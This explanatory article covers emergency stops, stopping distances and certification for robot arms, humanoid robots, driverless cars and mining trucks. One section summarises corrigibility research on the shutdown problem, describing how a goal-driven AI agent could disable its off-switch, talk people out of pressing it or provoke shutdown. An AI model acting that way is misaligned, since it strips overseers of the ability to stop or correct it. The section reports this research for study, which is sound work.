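# Off-switches for large robots and self-driving cars: why stopping can come too late, and what remote and automatic stops require

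## Emergency stops and the shutdown problem

An emergency stop is a control that quickly halts a machine's dangerous motion when ordinary control has failed. It is usually a big red button placed where a panicking person can find and hit it. Safety engineers treat it as a backup because it works only after somebody has noticed the danger and reached the button, whereas guards and sensors protect people without anyone having to act. *Robot stopping functions*, a safety manual for industrial robot arms, therefore classes the emergency stop as a complementary measure and rules out using it in place of safeguards.

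Engineers now have to fit stops to heavy machines that control their own movement, such as walking robots, driverless cars and mining trucks. Many of the rules they follow assume that a machine is harmless once it loses power.

An emergency stop that simply cuts the power can safely stop a factory robot arm, but not a walking humanoid robot or a car on a motorway. The button on the arm either cuts the power immediately or brakes the joints first, and the arm's base, bolted to the floor, holds it up. A humanoid robot that loses power in mid-stride falls uncontrollably, which *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) treats as a hazard in its own right. In the car, the button could cut the drive and leave the car rolling, or it could brake the car to a standstill and leave the passengers stationary in a lane of fast traffic.

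### What "off" means

Part of the trouble is that "off" can mean halting motion, removing energy or preventing a restart. Unplugging a desk fan does all three within a few seconds, but on a large machine one can happen without the others.

A machine can keep moving after its power is cut. Many electric drives have a function called Safe Torque Off, which stops the motor from producing turning force. According to Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, the function is meant to help prevent an unintended start-up rather than to stop a motor, and once it is activated, the drive coasts to a stop unless an outside force keeps it moving. Gravity can be such a force when a load is hanging from a cable or a truck is on a slope.

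A robot can also hold hazardous energy after it stops moving. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a technical manual from the US workplace-safety regulator, lists capacitors, springs and pressurised cylinders among the parts that can store it. A leaking hydraulic line can lose pressure and let an arm drop on a worker.

Then there is the restart. A machine can be motionless and dead and still start up again when someone, or some program, restores the power. The Siemens engineers Ding and colleagues built a work cell around the Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid, and programmed its safety logic to latch after every stop: the robot may not move again until an operator has cleared the cause and acknowledged the stop at a control panel. That is enough to keep the robot from setting off by itself, but nobody should climb inside a machine on the strength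 of it. For servicing and maintenance, OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* requires a longer sequence. Workers must:

- learn what energy the machine holds;
- shut it down in an orderly way;
- isolate it from its energy sources;
- fix a lock or a warning tag to each isolating device;
- make any stored energy safe;
- verify that the isolation has worked.

The rule explicitly excludes push buttons from the category of energy isolating devices. It requires an orderly shutdown because a stoppage can create new hazards for people nearby. The rule does not govern emergency stops during normal production, but it shows how much work remains after the button has stopped the machine. Anyone who comes to free or tow a stopped robot has to do some version of that work.

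### Stop categories

Engineers sort stops by what happens to the machine's power, using categories from IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. The motor maker JVL reproduces these categories in one of its manuals.

**Stop category 0** immediately removes power from the machine's actuators (the motors and other parts that move it). The standard classes this as an uncontrolled stop. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint in the company's arms brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path. Universal Robots uses this stop when the arm exceeds a safety limit or when the safety-related part of the control system develops a fault.

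**Stop category 1** brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power. A robot arm making this kind of stop stays on its path as it slows down. The emergency stop button on one of Omron's robot arms works this way. Omron warns that the arm keeps moving, and can still hurt someone, until the stop is complete.

**Stop category 2** is a controlled stop that leaves the power on. A typical example is a robot arm that shares its space with workers. When a sensor detects someone entering, the arm stops and holds its position under power while the control system checks that it doesn't move. Once the person has left, the arm may resume without anyone pressing a restart button. OSHA says the power is left on so that the arm can resume faster and the switches wear less.

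An emergency stop may use category 0 or category 1, but not category 2. The requirement, as quoted in JVL's manual, is that a risk assessment of the machine determines the choice between 0 and 1, and that the emergency stop must override every other function in every mode. Excluding category 2 makes sense because people press the button when control has failed, and a category 2 stop leaves the motors powered, with only the control system preventing them from moving again. Category 1 also relies on a controller, which has to bring the machine to rest before the power is cut. Category 0 relies on control the least, which is presumably why Universal Robots falls back on it when the safety controls themselves are faulty.

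A humanoid fits this scheme badly. In the Siemens cell, the emergency stop commands the robot to halt and stay standing in balance. Ding and colleagues say that this tentatively resembles category 1, but they leave the classification open because they have not verified the robot's internal stopping behaviour, or whether and when its power finally goes off. Category 1 ends with the power off, so a robot that must run its motors to stand is much closer to category 2 while standing, and the standard does not allow category 2 for an emergency stop. The robot could avoid this problem by sitting or kneeling before the power goes off, if it had the time and room and its controller still worked.

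### Safe states

Each of these stops is meant to leave the machine in a safe state, a condition in which the risk is low enough to accept. Judging whether the risk is low enough means considering the surroundings as well as the machine.

A machine is fail-passive if it is safe once it has lost power, so it needs neither energy nor computation to stay safe. Ding and colleagues put fixed industrial arms, collaborative robots and the automated guided vehicles that carry goods around factories in this class. Engineers can also calculate how often such a machine's emergency stop will fail dangerously. In a Siemens reference design, two monitored contactors (heavy electrical switches), which assessors know how to certify, disconnect the power. The calculated rate of dangerous failure for the pair is about 1.45 per billion hours.

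An active safe state is one that a machine can hold only while it has power and control. Ding and colleagues specify the G1 robot's safe state as "standing statically with balance", which the robot's own balancing software has to maintain. They have no failure rate for that software and could not certify the stop from end to end. People press an emergency stop when they think the machine's control has gone wrong, but this stop depends on an important part of that control still working.

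The term used for vehicles is "minimal risk condition", the stable, stopped state that an automated vehicle or robot should reach when it cannot continue. A minimal risk manoeuvre is the movement that brings it there, such as pulling over. "Minimal" means as low as the vehicle can manage. A car stopped on the hard shoulder with its engine off is close to a minimal risk condition, but a car stopped the same way in the middle lane is not.

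A car is fail-passive once it is parked in a good spot, but it still needs to steer and brake on the way there. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which covers site machinery rather than ordinary cars, likewise requires that if the supply to a machine's power steering fails, the driver can still steer until the machine stops. The regulation also exempts travel from its general section on stopping and has separate rules for slowing, braking and immobilising a machine that drives.

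### What sets off a stop

A person beside the machine can trigger a stop by pressing a button or letting go of one. Workers who program a robot arm at close range hold an enabling device, a three-position switch that lets the arm move only while it is in the middle position. Releasing the switch stops the arm, and so does squeezing it hard, as a startled person may well do.

In a remote stop, a person at a distance sends the command over a link. In an automatic stop, a sensor, fault detector or timer triggers the stop without a person. The European Union's rules for remote-controlled machinery combine the two. Such a machine must stop immediately if it receives a stop signal, if the driver loses control, if the system detects a fault in one of its safety-related parts, or if a validation signal fails to arrive within a specified time. The validation signal is a form of heartbeat, a regular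 signal whose absence for a set time makes the machine stop, so a broken link also triggers a stop. Without a heartbeat, a broken link would disable the remote stop, possibly without anyone noticing.

The Siemens cell has a stop button for people nearby and two automatic triggers: a light curtain, which detects anyone who crosses its beams on the open side of the cell, and a timer that runs out when the wireless link goes silent. All three cause the same standing halt. This is a design choice, since different triggers can cause different categories of stop. On the Omron arm, the button causes a category 1 stop, while the sensors cause a category 2 protective stop.

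A stop button on a driverless truck is of little use to someone watching from the far side of a quarry. A remote stop is only as reliable as its communication link, and the usefulness of an automatic stop depends on which condition its designers chose to detect.

### Agents that accept being switched off

All of this assumes that the machine's software won't act to keep itself running. A separate literature in AI theory does not make that assumption.

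Corrigibility is an AI agent's disposition to accept correction, including being altered or switched off. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) require more than obedience. A corrigible agent must also not manipulate or deceive its programmers, must tend to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and must preserve the programmers' ability to shut down both it and any agents it builds. The shutdown problem, a small test case for corrigibility, is how to design a useful agent that shuts down when told to and does not try to prevent or cause the order. An agent pursuing almost any goal will achieve more of it by staying on, which gives it a reason to disable the button or talk people out of pressing it. If the designers compensate by making shutdown very rewarding, the agent gains a reason to provoke one. Soares and colleagues acknowledge that simple programs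 don't have this problem, which arises only in agents capable enough to consider these options.

They were studying a toy model and didn't expect anyone to fit its button to a real machine. For convenience, they assumed that somebody could already specify what safe shutdown is, though they acknowledge in a footnote that this is unrealistic and that the specification is a hard problem in itself. Late in the paper, they imagine an agent that has begun to put up a building, and ask whether it should let go of its heavy machinery as soon as the signal arrives, even if that endangers people nearby. The humanoid poses the same problem. Machine-safety engineers have worked out in detail what a safe stop involves, but they assume that the software has no aims of its own.

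The two groups could ignore each other as long as robots ran narrow control programs and general-purpose AI models did not control physical machines. That separation began to break down in the autumn of 2026. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, connected the company's GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference image, with striking results after five attempts.

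In a larger test in November, reported in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice episodes on each of ten household and industrial tasks, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested on ten new scenes per task. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, but none got any laundry into the washing machine. The simulated robot was a Unitree G1, the humanoid for which Ding and colleagues could not certify a stop.

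Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), an analysis of an index of robot-control benchmarks, puts language models in first and second place, ahead of every system with an architecture specific to robot control. By its measure, relative capability rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous year. The results establish that language models, the kind of agent the theorists had in mind, can now operate the kind of machine that worries engineers. Robots are still slow, however, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. None of Artificial Analysis' ten tasks included an order to stop, so the results don't show how such a model would respond to one.

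How a language model controls a robot affects how the robot can be stopped. In earlier tests, the AI company Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they drove a robot's joints directly, and did much better when they supervised a pretrained controller. In the second design, the language model chooses what to do and the controller keeps the body upright. An operator could cut off the language model and leave the controller running, so that the robot stands idle instead of falling. This would not help if the fault lay in the controller, and it might not be enough if the robot were holding something heavy over somebody.

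## How long a stop takes, and when it comes too late

A machine keeps moving after someone orders it to stop. How far it travels depends mainly on its speed and how long the order takes to reach the brakes. With a fast or heavy machine, it can be too late to order a stop by the time anyone can see that something is wrong.

### Where the time goes

A person or sensor first has to notice the danger. Then a person or program decides to stop the machine and sends the command, the brakes or motors respond, and the machine slows down. Ding and colleagues used data sheets, system settings and measurements to work out how long each step takes for the humanoid in the Siemens work cell.

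| Stage | What happens in the cell | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The light curtain detects somebody crossing it | 11 ms |
| Deciding | The safety controller reads the signal and runs its program | 19–50 ms |
| Sending | The command crosses the wireless link | 30–39 ms, with a limit of 192 ms |
| Actuating | The robot's computer receives the command and acts on it | 5–20 ms |
| Braking | The robot comes to a standstill | 0.3–1.0 s |

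They put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, nearly all of it the robot's own movement. That total seems to include only 39 ms for the wireless link. If the command takes the full 192 ms allowed before the system treats the link as lost, the total is closer to 1.3 seconds.

None of these five stages involves a person. Someone who has to look up, work out what the robot is doing and reach for a button can easily take longer than all five stages together.

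### A car and an obstacle 30 metres ahead

The distance a vehicle needs to stop is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t is all the delay before braking starts and a is the rate at which the brakes slow it down. The first term is the ground it covers before braking and the second is the braking distance. Doubling the speed doubles the first term and quadruples the second. The formula treats the brakes as biting fully at once, so the moment that real brakes need to build up force belongs in t.

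A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) needs 13.8 m to stop if it brakes hard, at 7 m/s². If an obstacle is 30 m ahead, the car can travel another 16.2 m before braking, which takes about 1.17 seconds. The table shows what happens with shorter and longer delays, and the highest speed from which the car could still have stopped in time.

| Delay before braking | Result at 50 km/h | Highest speed that allows a stop within 30 m |
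|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | Stops with 9.3 m to spare | 62 km/h |
| 1 s | Stops with 2.3 m to spare | 53 km/h |
| 1.5 s | Hits at 29 km/h | 45 km/h |
| 2 s | Hits at 46 km/h | 39 km/h |
| 5 s | Hits at 50 km/h, before the brakes bite | 20 km/h |

The impact speed rises steeply once the deadline has passed. Missing it by a third of a second means a collision at 29 km/h, because a braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres. A delay of 2 seconds leaves only 2.2 m for braking. Pressing the button can no longer prevent the collision, but it is still worthwhile because a slower impact does less harm.

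Better brakes would not help much here. Raising the deceleration from 7 to 8 m/s² shortens the stop by 1.7 m, about the same as cutting the delay by an eighth of a second. With a 2-second delay, a car going slower than about 100 km/h travels farther before it starts braking than it does while braking.

### Separation distances in factories

Around a fixed machine, the person does the approaching. An engineer who installs a light curtain has to place it far enough out that the machine will have stopped by the time anyone who crosses the curtain can reach it. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of the standard ISO 13855, calls this the separation distance. The formula, which the safety-equipment maker Pilz sets out in *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, is

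S = K·T + D + Z

- S is the separation distance.
- K is the speed at which the person approaches: 1.6 m/s for walking, 2 m/s for a reaching hand or arm.
- T is the time from the sensor's reaction until the machine is no longer dangerous. An engineer who measures it must take the longest of ten measurements.
- D is how far part of the body can get past the sensor before the sensor reacts.
- Z is an allowance for such things as measurement error and weakening brakes.

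DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from Germany's accident insurers, applies the formula to a robot with a three-dimensional sensor that monitors the space around it. The system takes 0.3 seconds to stop the robot, and a person walks 480 mm in that time. The sensor can detect an upper arm but might miss a forearm, so D is 388 mm. Allowances of 105 mm bring the separation distance to 973 mm.

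Less than half of that distance comes from the stopping time. With a slightly coarser sensor, which reliably detects objects of 70 mm instead of 55 mm, the engineer has to allow for a whole outstretched arm, and the separation distance grows to 1,450 mm. Doubling the stopping time would have increased the distance by almost the same amount. The calculation also assumes that people walk, and the ISO standard does not cover running, jumping or falling.

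The 2024 edition also covers machines that travel, by adding a term for the distance the hazard can move. For a machine moving at a steady speed, Pilz's version of this term equals the stopping distance, calculated as in the car example. Suppose a mobile robot moving at 1 m/s takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 1 m/s². It needs 1.2 seconds to stop and covers 0.7 m. In that time a person can walk 1.9 m towards it, so its sensor has to detect the person at least 2.6 m away, plus any allowance for reach or error.

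This is a serious constraint for a humanoid because it stops slowly. In the Siemens cell, the worst-case stop takes 1.1 seconds, which at walking speed requires about 1.8 m between the light curtain and the hazard. The whole cell measures only 3 m by 1.5 m. The robot can also walk towards the curtain, so Ding and colleagues restrict where and how fast it may walk. They don't present the resulting distance as certified.

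### Following distance on the road

On a road, the thing to avoid hitting is often another moving car. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of rules called responsibility-sensitive safety, which includes a minimum following distance. They worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. Their rule covers a bad case: the car in front brakes hard, and the car behind speeds up until it reacts and then brakes less hard. In slightly simplified notation, the minimum gap is

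d = v₁·ρ + ½·a₁·ρ² + (v₁ + a₁·ρ)²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂)

or zero, if the result is negative.

- v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ is the speed of the front car.
- ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time.
- a₁ is the most that the rear car may accelerate during the response time.
- b₁ is the least deceleration that the rear car must then achieve.
- b₂ is the greatest deceleration that the rear car has to expect from the front car.

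The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, and the third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The formula subtracts the last term, which is the front car's braking distance. If the front car is stationary and the rear car doesn't accelerate, the formula reduces to v·t + v²/(2a).

With both cars at 50 km/h, a response time of 1 second, and illustrative values of 2 m/s² for a₁, 7 m/s² for b₁ and 9 m/s² for b₂, the minimum gap is about 22 m. Any smaller gap counts as dangerous, even if both cars are driving normally. The rear car may still accelerate at up to a₁ during the response time ρ, but after that it must brake at b₁ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, provided that the front car doesn't brake harder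 than b₂ or roll backwards. Two cars meeting head-on in one lane need a gap that covers the stopping distances of both. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a later formal verification of the model, has separate safety theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and in opposite directions.

The guarantee holds only if the front car slows no faster than b₂. A front car that runs into a stationary lorry stops far more abruptly than its brakes could stop it, so the proof no longer covers the car behind. A cautious designer could set b₂ very high. In the extreme case, the rear car has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, which lengthens the gap in the example from 22 m to 33 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think traffic could not flow normally under that assumption, and argue that regulators should set the values.

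They offer a car that never causes a crash, under a definition of fault that they base on the legal duty of care. They don't promise that the car will never be in a crash, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop other cars from swerving into it. The only way to rule that out is to keep the car off the road.

### When a collision is already certain

Roboticists have a more general term for when it is too late to stop. A robot is in an "inevitable collision state" if it will eventually hit something whatever path it takes (Fraichard and Asama, 2004, *Inevitable collision states*). *The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) gives the example of a vehicle moving at 100 km/h with a wall 2 m ahead. Neither steering nor braking can prevent the crash.

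To find these states, engineers can compute a backward reachable set, which is all the states from which a machine can reach some target within a given time. If the target is a safe outcome, such as a car at rest and clear of the obstacle, the computation works backwards from it to find every combination of position, speed and heading from which some possible steering and braking leads there without a collision on the way. From any state outside the set, it is too late to reach the safe outcome, at least within the time considered. *Computation of avoidance regions for driver assistance systems* (2019) sets up the problem in roughly this form, with limits on how hard the car can accelerate, brake and turn. Engineers can also start from the obstacle and work out how much larger it effectively becomes when they account for the robot's momentum, as Lawitzky, Nicklas and colleagues (2014) did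 for robots among stationary obstacles in *Determining states of inevitable collision using reachability analysis*.

A car that can only brake in a straight line cannot stop in time once it is closer to an obstacle than its braking distance, which is 13.8 m at 50 km/h. That limit assumes the brakes are already engaged. An emergency stop that takes 2 seconds to reach the brakes has to start 41.6 m from the obstacle. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 30 m ahead, that stop would have had to start almost a second earlier, when nobody was in the road. An onboard system that reacts within a second can still stop the car, and a car that can steer might avoid the pedestrian even if it reacts later. The latest moment to start a stop therefore depends on who or what triggers it, and it comes earlier for a person with a remote button than for the onboard system.

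The point of no return can also be far from the harm. LaValle imagines a small aeroplane flying into a network of caves. Once inside, it may be unable to avoid hitting a wall, even if it flies on for some time first. The states to avoid then include every position outside the cave from which the plane can no longer turn away from the entrance. A monitor that detected only nearby walls would raise the alarm too late.

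An emergency stop may not prevent a collision with a moving obstacle, because it can leave the robot in the obstacle's path. *A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (Fraichard, 2007) considers an object that approaches at a constant speed. The robot has to stop and then reverse until it is backing away as fast as the object is coming. If both are travelling at 50 km/h and the robot can brake and accelerate in reverse at 7 m/s², it needs a gap of 55 m, four times the braking distance for a stationary obstacle.

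Among stationary objects, Fraichard says, a machine need only look as far ahead as the time it takes to stop. Among moving ones, a collision can be inevitable and still lie arbitrarily far in the future, so a full guarantee of safety requires an unlimited horizon and complete knowledge of how everything nearby will move. No real vehicle has that knowledge. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) gives the example of a car that swerves into another's path and leaves it no way to avoid a collision. The paper aims only for a horizon long enough to make collisions less likely. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* sets a weaker goal, guaranteeing only that the robot will be at rest if a collision happens. That is reasonable for a slow robot in a corridor, where people can walk around it, but much less so for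 a car on a motorway.

These definitions all treat a collision as the harm to avoid. A walking robot can also hurt somebody by falling over, so the test for it is whether it is in a stoppable state, one from which its stopping routine will probably end safely.

### Loaded mining trucks

The stopping formula for a car also applies to a mining truck, but the truck's weight and the slopes it works on make its deceleration much smaller. Mines in British Columbia began testing truck brakes in 1969, after an accident in which a dump truck's service brakes failed. According to *Ten Years Experience with Brake Testing of Large Mining Trucks*, mine operators and manufacturers later carried out more than 10,000 tests on trucks with capacities of 35 to 350 tons. They tested every truck fully loaded, on downhill slopes of 8 to 11 per cent.

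A downhill slope lengthens the stop because gravity pulls against the brakes. A 10 per cent grade takes away almost 1 m/s² of deceleration. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² on the level loses about a seventh of its braking. Suppose a loaded truck brakes at 2 m/s² on the level; it loses almost half. From 40 km/h, the truck's braking distance grows from 31 m on the level to 60 m on the slope, compared with 9 m for the car on the level. A 2-second delay before braking adds another 22 m, so the truck needs more than 80 m to stop on the slope.

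A vehicle on a descent cannot stop if its brakes weaken so much that they only match the pull of gravity. Large trucks normally rely on a separate retarding system to hold their speed downhill. *Observations Concerning On-Site Brake Testing of Large Mining Trucks in British Columbia* reports that some results from an earlier series of more than 600 tests were good enough to estimate a likely "runaway" speed for a truck whose retarder fails. An emergency stop that relies on the service brakes would have to come before the truck reached that speed.

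Brake tests also leave out most of the delay. The British Columbia testers measured stopping distance from where the service brakes were applied, and an older edition of ISO's brake standard for earth-moving machines (ISO, 1996) likewise counted deceleration from the moment the brake control started to move. That made sense with a driver in the cab, whose reactions were a separate matter. A driverless truck can pass the same test and still stop too late, because the test does not cover delays in its sensors, software or radio link.

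### Speed limits as part of the off-switch

Once a machine has left the factory, its brakes and its command link are more or less fixed. Its speed, and the distance it keeps from other things, are easier to change. If a stop has a delay t and a deceleration a, and the way ahead is clear for a distance s, the highest speed at which the stop still works is

v = √(a²t² + 2as) − at

This formula gives the last column of the car table. When the delay is long, the result is close to s divided by t, and the quality of the brakes makes little difference. With a 5-second delay, an operator can stop a car within 30 m if it is travelling at 20 km/h, but at 50 km/h the impact comes before the brakes engage.

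Some robots apply a rule of this kind continuously. Several museum guide robots of the 1990s and early 2000s used a method called the dynamic window, which allows only speeds from which the robot can stop before hitting an object. They moved at up to 1 m/s. But the method treats people as stationary, and Fraichard suspects the robots avoided collisions only because visitors kept out of their way.

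Guidance for mining trucks from the New South Wales Government in Australia bases the acceptable stopping distance on the steepest grade where the truck is designed to work. It also uses brake test results to calculate the steepest grade on which the truck may operate.

A train often needs more distance to stop than its driver can see, so railways have long used signals to keep trains apart and to warn drivers to slow down well before a red light comes into view. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, notes that the US Congress required continuous brakes on interstate trains as early as 1893, so that the engineer could control a train's speed.

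All of these limits slow the machine down and cost its owner money, so the owner has a reason to set them loosely. The limits also have to hold when the machine malfunctions. If the software that drives a truck is also the only thing keeping it below 20 km/h, a fault in that software can let the truck go too fast for its emergency stop to work.

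## Robots that become dangerous when their power is cut

A walking robot uses its motors to stay upright as well as to move, so it can remain in a safe state only while its power and controller are working. Machine-safety standards treat the unpowered state as safe, but a two-legged robot has no safe unpowered state. Ding and colleagues call this mismatch the fail-passive gap.

A falling humanoid can hurt people. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the report of a study group at the engineering association IEEE, puts the average humanoid at 163 cm and 66 kg. The report compares humanoids with collaborative robot arms, which limit the force of any contact with people nearby. A humanoid can also tip over onto someone it was not touching, and one of that weight could trap a small child or an elderly person underneath.

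### Why the robot falls

A standing robot is an upside-down pendulum, with most of its weight high above a small base. Once it leans, gravity pulls it further over, and the pull grows with the lean. If the robot starts at rest with its joints locked, a small lean grows as

θ(t) = θ₀·cosh(t·√(g/h))

where θ₀ is the initial lean, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the height of the centre of mass. With h at 0.8 m, a lean of 2 degrees becomes 6 degrees after half a second and more than 30 degrees after a second. Brakes that lock the joints, like those on a factory arm, would therefore not keep the robot up. Without brakes it would buckle at the knees as well.

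Stopping in mid-stride is harder than standing. A walking robot falls forwards for part of each step and catches itself with the next foot. To stop, it has to place that foot at the "capture point", which in the simplest model is v·√(h/g) ahead of the centre of mass, where v is the robot's forward speed. At 1 m/s, with h again at 0.8 m, that is 29 cm. If the robot is told to stop while one foot is in the air, it generally has to finish the step before it can stand still. Ding and colleagues conclude that any safety distance has to allow for a stop that begins on one foot, because it takes longer.

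A humanoid robot that stops too abruptly can throw itself off balance and fall, whereas a car on a good road stops sooner the harder it brakes.

Four-legged robots are steadier than two-legged ones, but cutting their power can still be dangerous. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, from the manual for its four-legged RBQ robot, warns that the legs do not lock when the power goes off. The robot can still slide or roll on slopes, stairs or slippery floors. The manual describes two emergency controls. The button on the robot's back puts the joints into "high damping", in which they resist movement but no longer follow commands, so the robot may sink to the floor. The emergency button in the app cuts power to all the motors.

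Cutting the power is less dangerous with a robot arm bolted to the floor. Spring-loaded brakes can hold its joints without power, but a gripper that needs electricity or suction to grip will drop its load.

### Performance levels and failure rates

Engineers rate a safety function, such as an emergency stop, by how often it fails dangerously, meaning it would not work when needed. ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, sorts these functions into performance levels from a (the lowest) to e (the highest). Level d requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, and level e fewer than one per ten million.

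To calculate the rate, an engineer needs to know:

- how much redundancy the system has;
- how long its parts last, on average, before they fail dangerously;
- what share of dangerous failures the system detects by itself;
- how well it resists faults that disable both of its redundant channels together.

The Siemens reference design for an ordinary emergency stop does well on all of these. It has two contactors, so if one sticks, the other can still disconnect the power. The system monitors both and detects at least 99 per cent of dangerous failures. Engineers can estimate a contactor's lifetime from the number of times it can switch before wearing out.

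Ding and colleagues divide the stop into detection, evaluation and reaction, and compare the reference design with their humanoid cell.

| Part of the stop | Reference design | Dangerous failures per billion hours | Humanoid cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency stop button | 0.9 | Light curtain and emergency stop button |
| Evaluation | Safety controller | 5.0 | Safety controller |
| Reaction | Two contactors cut the power | 1.5 | Wireless command, then the robot balances to a halt |
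| Total | | 7.4 | No figure |

The reference design has a total rate of one dangerous failure in about 136 million hours, or more than 15,000 years of continuous use, which is well within level e. These figures cover only the reference design's own components. Ding and colleagues have not yet calculated rates for the sensors and controller in the humanoid cell. They could do so with established methods, but no such method exists for the robot's reaction.

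### Where certification ends

In Ding and colleagues' cell, a Unitree G1 carries small cubes between two workstations along a conveyor. They built as much of the stop as they could from parts that assessors know how to certify, to find out which parts of it could not be built that way.

On the robot, a program on an ordinary Linux computer receives the stop command by radio and passes it to the manufacturer's balancing software. The computer is not safety-rated, so the program cannot be part of a certified stop. Safety-rated hardware could fix that, but the stop would still depend on the balancing software, which has no established failure rate, no documented behaviour under faults and no standard that covers it.

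A contactor wears out in ways its maker can measure in a laboratory. Balancing software can fail because of a bug, a lost sensor signal, a motor at its limit or a push too strong to recover from. How often it fails depends on where the robot works and what it is doing, so a rate measured in one factory may not apply in another.

Nearly all of the 1.1-second worst-case stopping time comes from the part of the stop that nobody can certify, so the distance between the light curtain and the robot depends mainly on how long that part takes. Ding and colleagues can only measure this time.

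Tests of radio link failure involved switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting an antenna, unplugging the network cable and stopping the safety controller, three times each. In all 12 trials the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the company's humanoid, Digit, once relied on a safety controller outside the robot and fell when communication with that controller failed. Agility then put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the new controller's safety functions meet performance level d. Agility still kept every Digit it deployed behind barriers because of the risks from the robot's movement and stability.

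Twelve successes in a row are encouraging, but a robot that falls in one in five such stops would still have about a 7 per cent chance of passing the same test. Ding and colleagues leave stopping distances at different speeds, false alarms and long-term reliability to a later study.

### Which states allow a safe stop

Even without a certified stop, it would help to know when the robot can stop safely. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to predict this for the G1. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens, included three of the four authors of the later study of the cell. They define a value for every state x in which the order to stop might arrive:

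V_stop(x) = Pr(the robot reaches the terminal pose within T_max and stays safe until then | the stop starts in x)

- x is the robot's state, including the positions and speeds of its joints.
- The terminal pose is an upright stance with both feet on the ground and the arms in a set position.
- "Safe" means that the robot stays balanced, hits nothing it is forbidden to hit and keeps its joints within their limits.
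- T_max is the time allowed for the stop.

A state is stoppable if V_stop(x) is at least α, a threshold the designer chooses. With α at 0.95, the stop has to succeed at least 19 times in 20. V_stop(x) depends on the stopping routine as well as the robot, so a better routine makes more states stoppable.

The network, which Sun and colleagues call a monitor, estimates V_stop as the robot works. It is meant to trigger a stop when the estimate falls below α, while the stop still has a good chance of succeeding. This works only if that chance falls gradually. If a slip takes it from 0.99 to 0.2 between two readings, the warning comes too late.

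Engineers can sometimes calculate such values exactly by working backwards from the safe outcome, as with the reachable sets used for cars. A humanoid has too many moving parts for that. The G1 in this study has 29 joints, each with an angle and a speed, and 12 more numbers describe its body's position, orientation and motion. A grid with only ten values for each of these 70 numbers would have 10⁷⁰ cells.

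Sun and colleagues estimated the values from examples instead. They took states from runs of the task, loaded each one into a simulator and ran the stopping routine from there. They labelled a state 1 if the simulated robot reached the terminal pose safely and 0 if it didn't. Testing the same states on a real robot would have been slow and would have damaged it.

Each simulated stop either succeeds or fails, but a network trained on enough of them can learn the probability of success, because its error is smallest when its output for a state matches the proportion of stops that succeed from there. Sun and colleagues rely on this argument, which holds only if every example counts equally, but their training method gives successes and failures different weights. If failures counted three times as much as successes, the network would output 0.75 for a state with a true success probability of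 0.9. The monitor's output is therefore better treated as a score than as a probability until someone has checked it against actual success rates.

Most moments in a normal run are easy to classify and add little to the network's training. Sun and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, which concentrates the labelling where the network makes mistakes. They trained the network on three runs, checked its errors on a separate set of examples, and added three more runs. They sampled the new runs densely where the errors had been large and sparsely elsewhere, then retrained the network and repeated the process.

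### How well the monitor works

The robot had to take an object from a conveyor cart, carry it to another area and release it. When Sun and colleagues sampled the simulated runs evenly, about 28 per cent of the states were unstoppable, meaning that an emergency stop at that moment would have gone wrong.

In these failures, the robot typically stayed upright with its legs in place, but its upper body hit something during the stop, mostly while it was picking up or putting down the object. Sun and colleagues had trained the stopping routine without any information about the surroundings, so it moved the arms to their set position whatever was in the way. A routine that took account of the conveyor might prevent more accidents than a better monitor would.

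The table gives the monitor's accuracy on states that it had not seen in training.

| Test | Sampling | Training data | Stoppable states recognised | Unstoppable states recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Targeted | 7,339 states from 54 runs | 94.3% | 87.9% |
| Simulation | Even | 7,212 states from 30 runs | 96.4% | 78.3% |
| Simulation | Even | 12,564 states from 54 runs | 94.8% | 89.2% |
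| Real robot | Targeted | 4,099 states from 33 runs | 70.0% | 94.1% |
| Real robot | Even | 4,169 states from 20 runs | 82.2% | 88.7% |
| Real robot | Even | 6,820 states from 33 runs | 77.3% | 93.3% |

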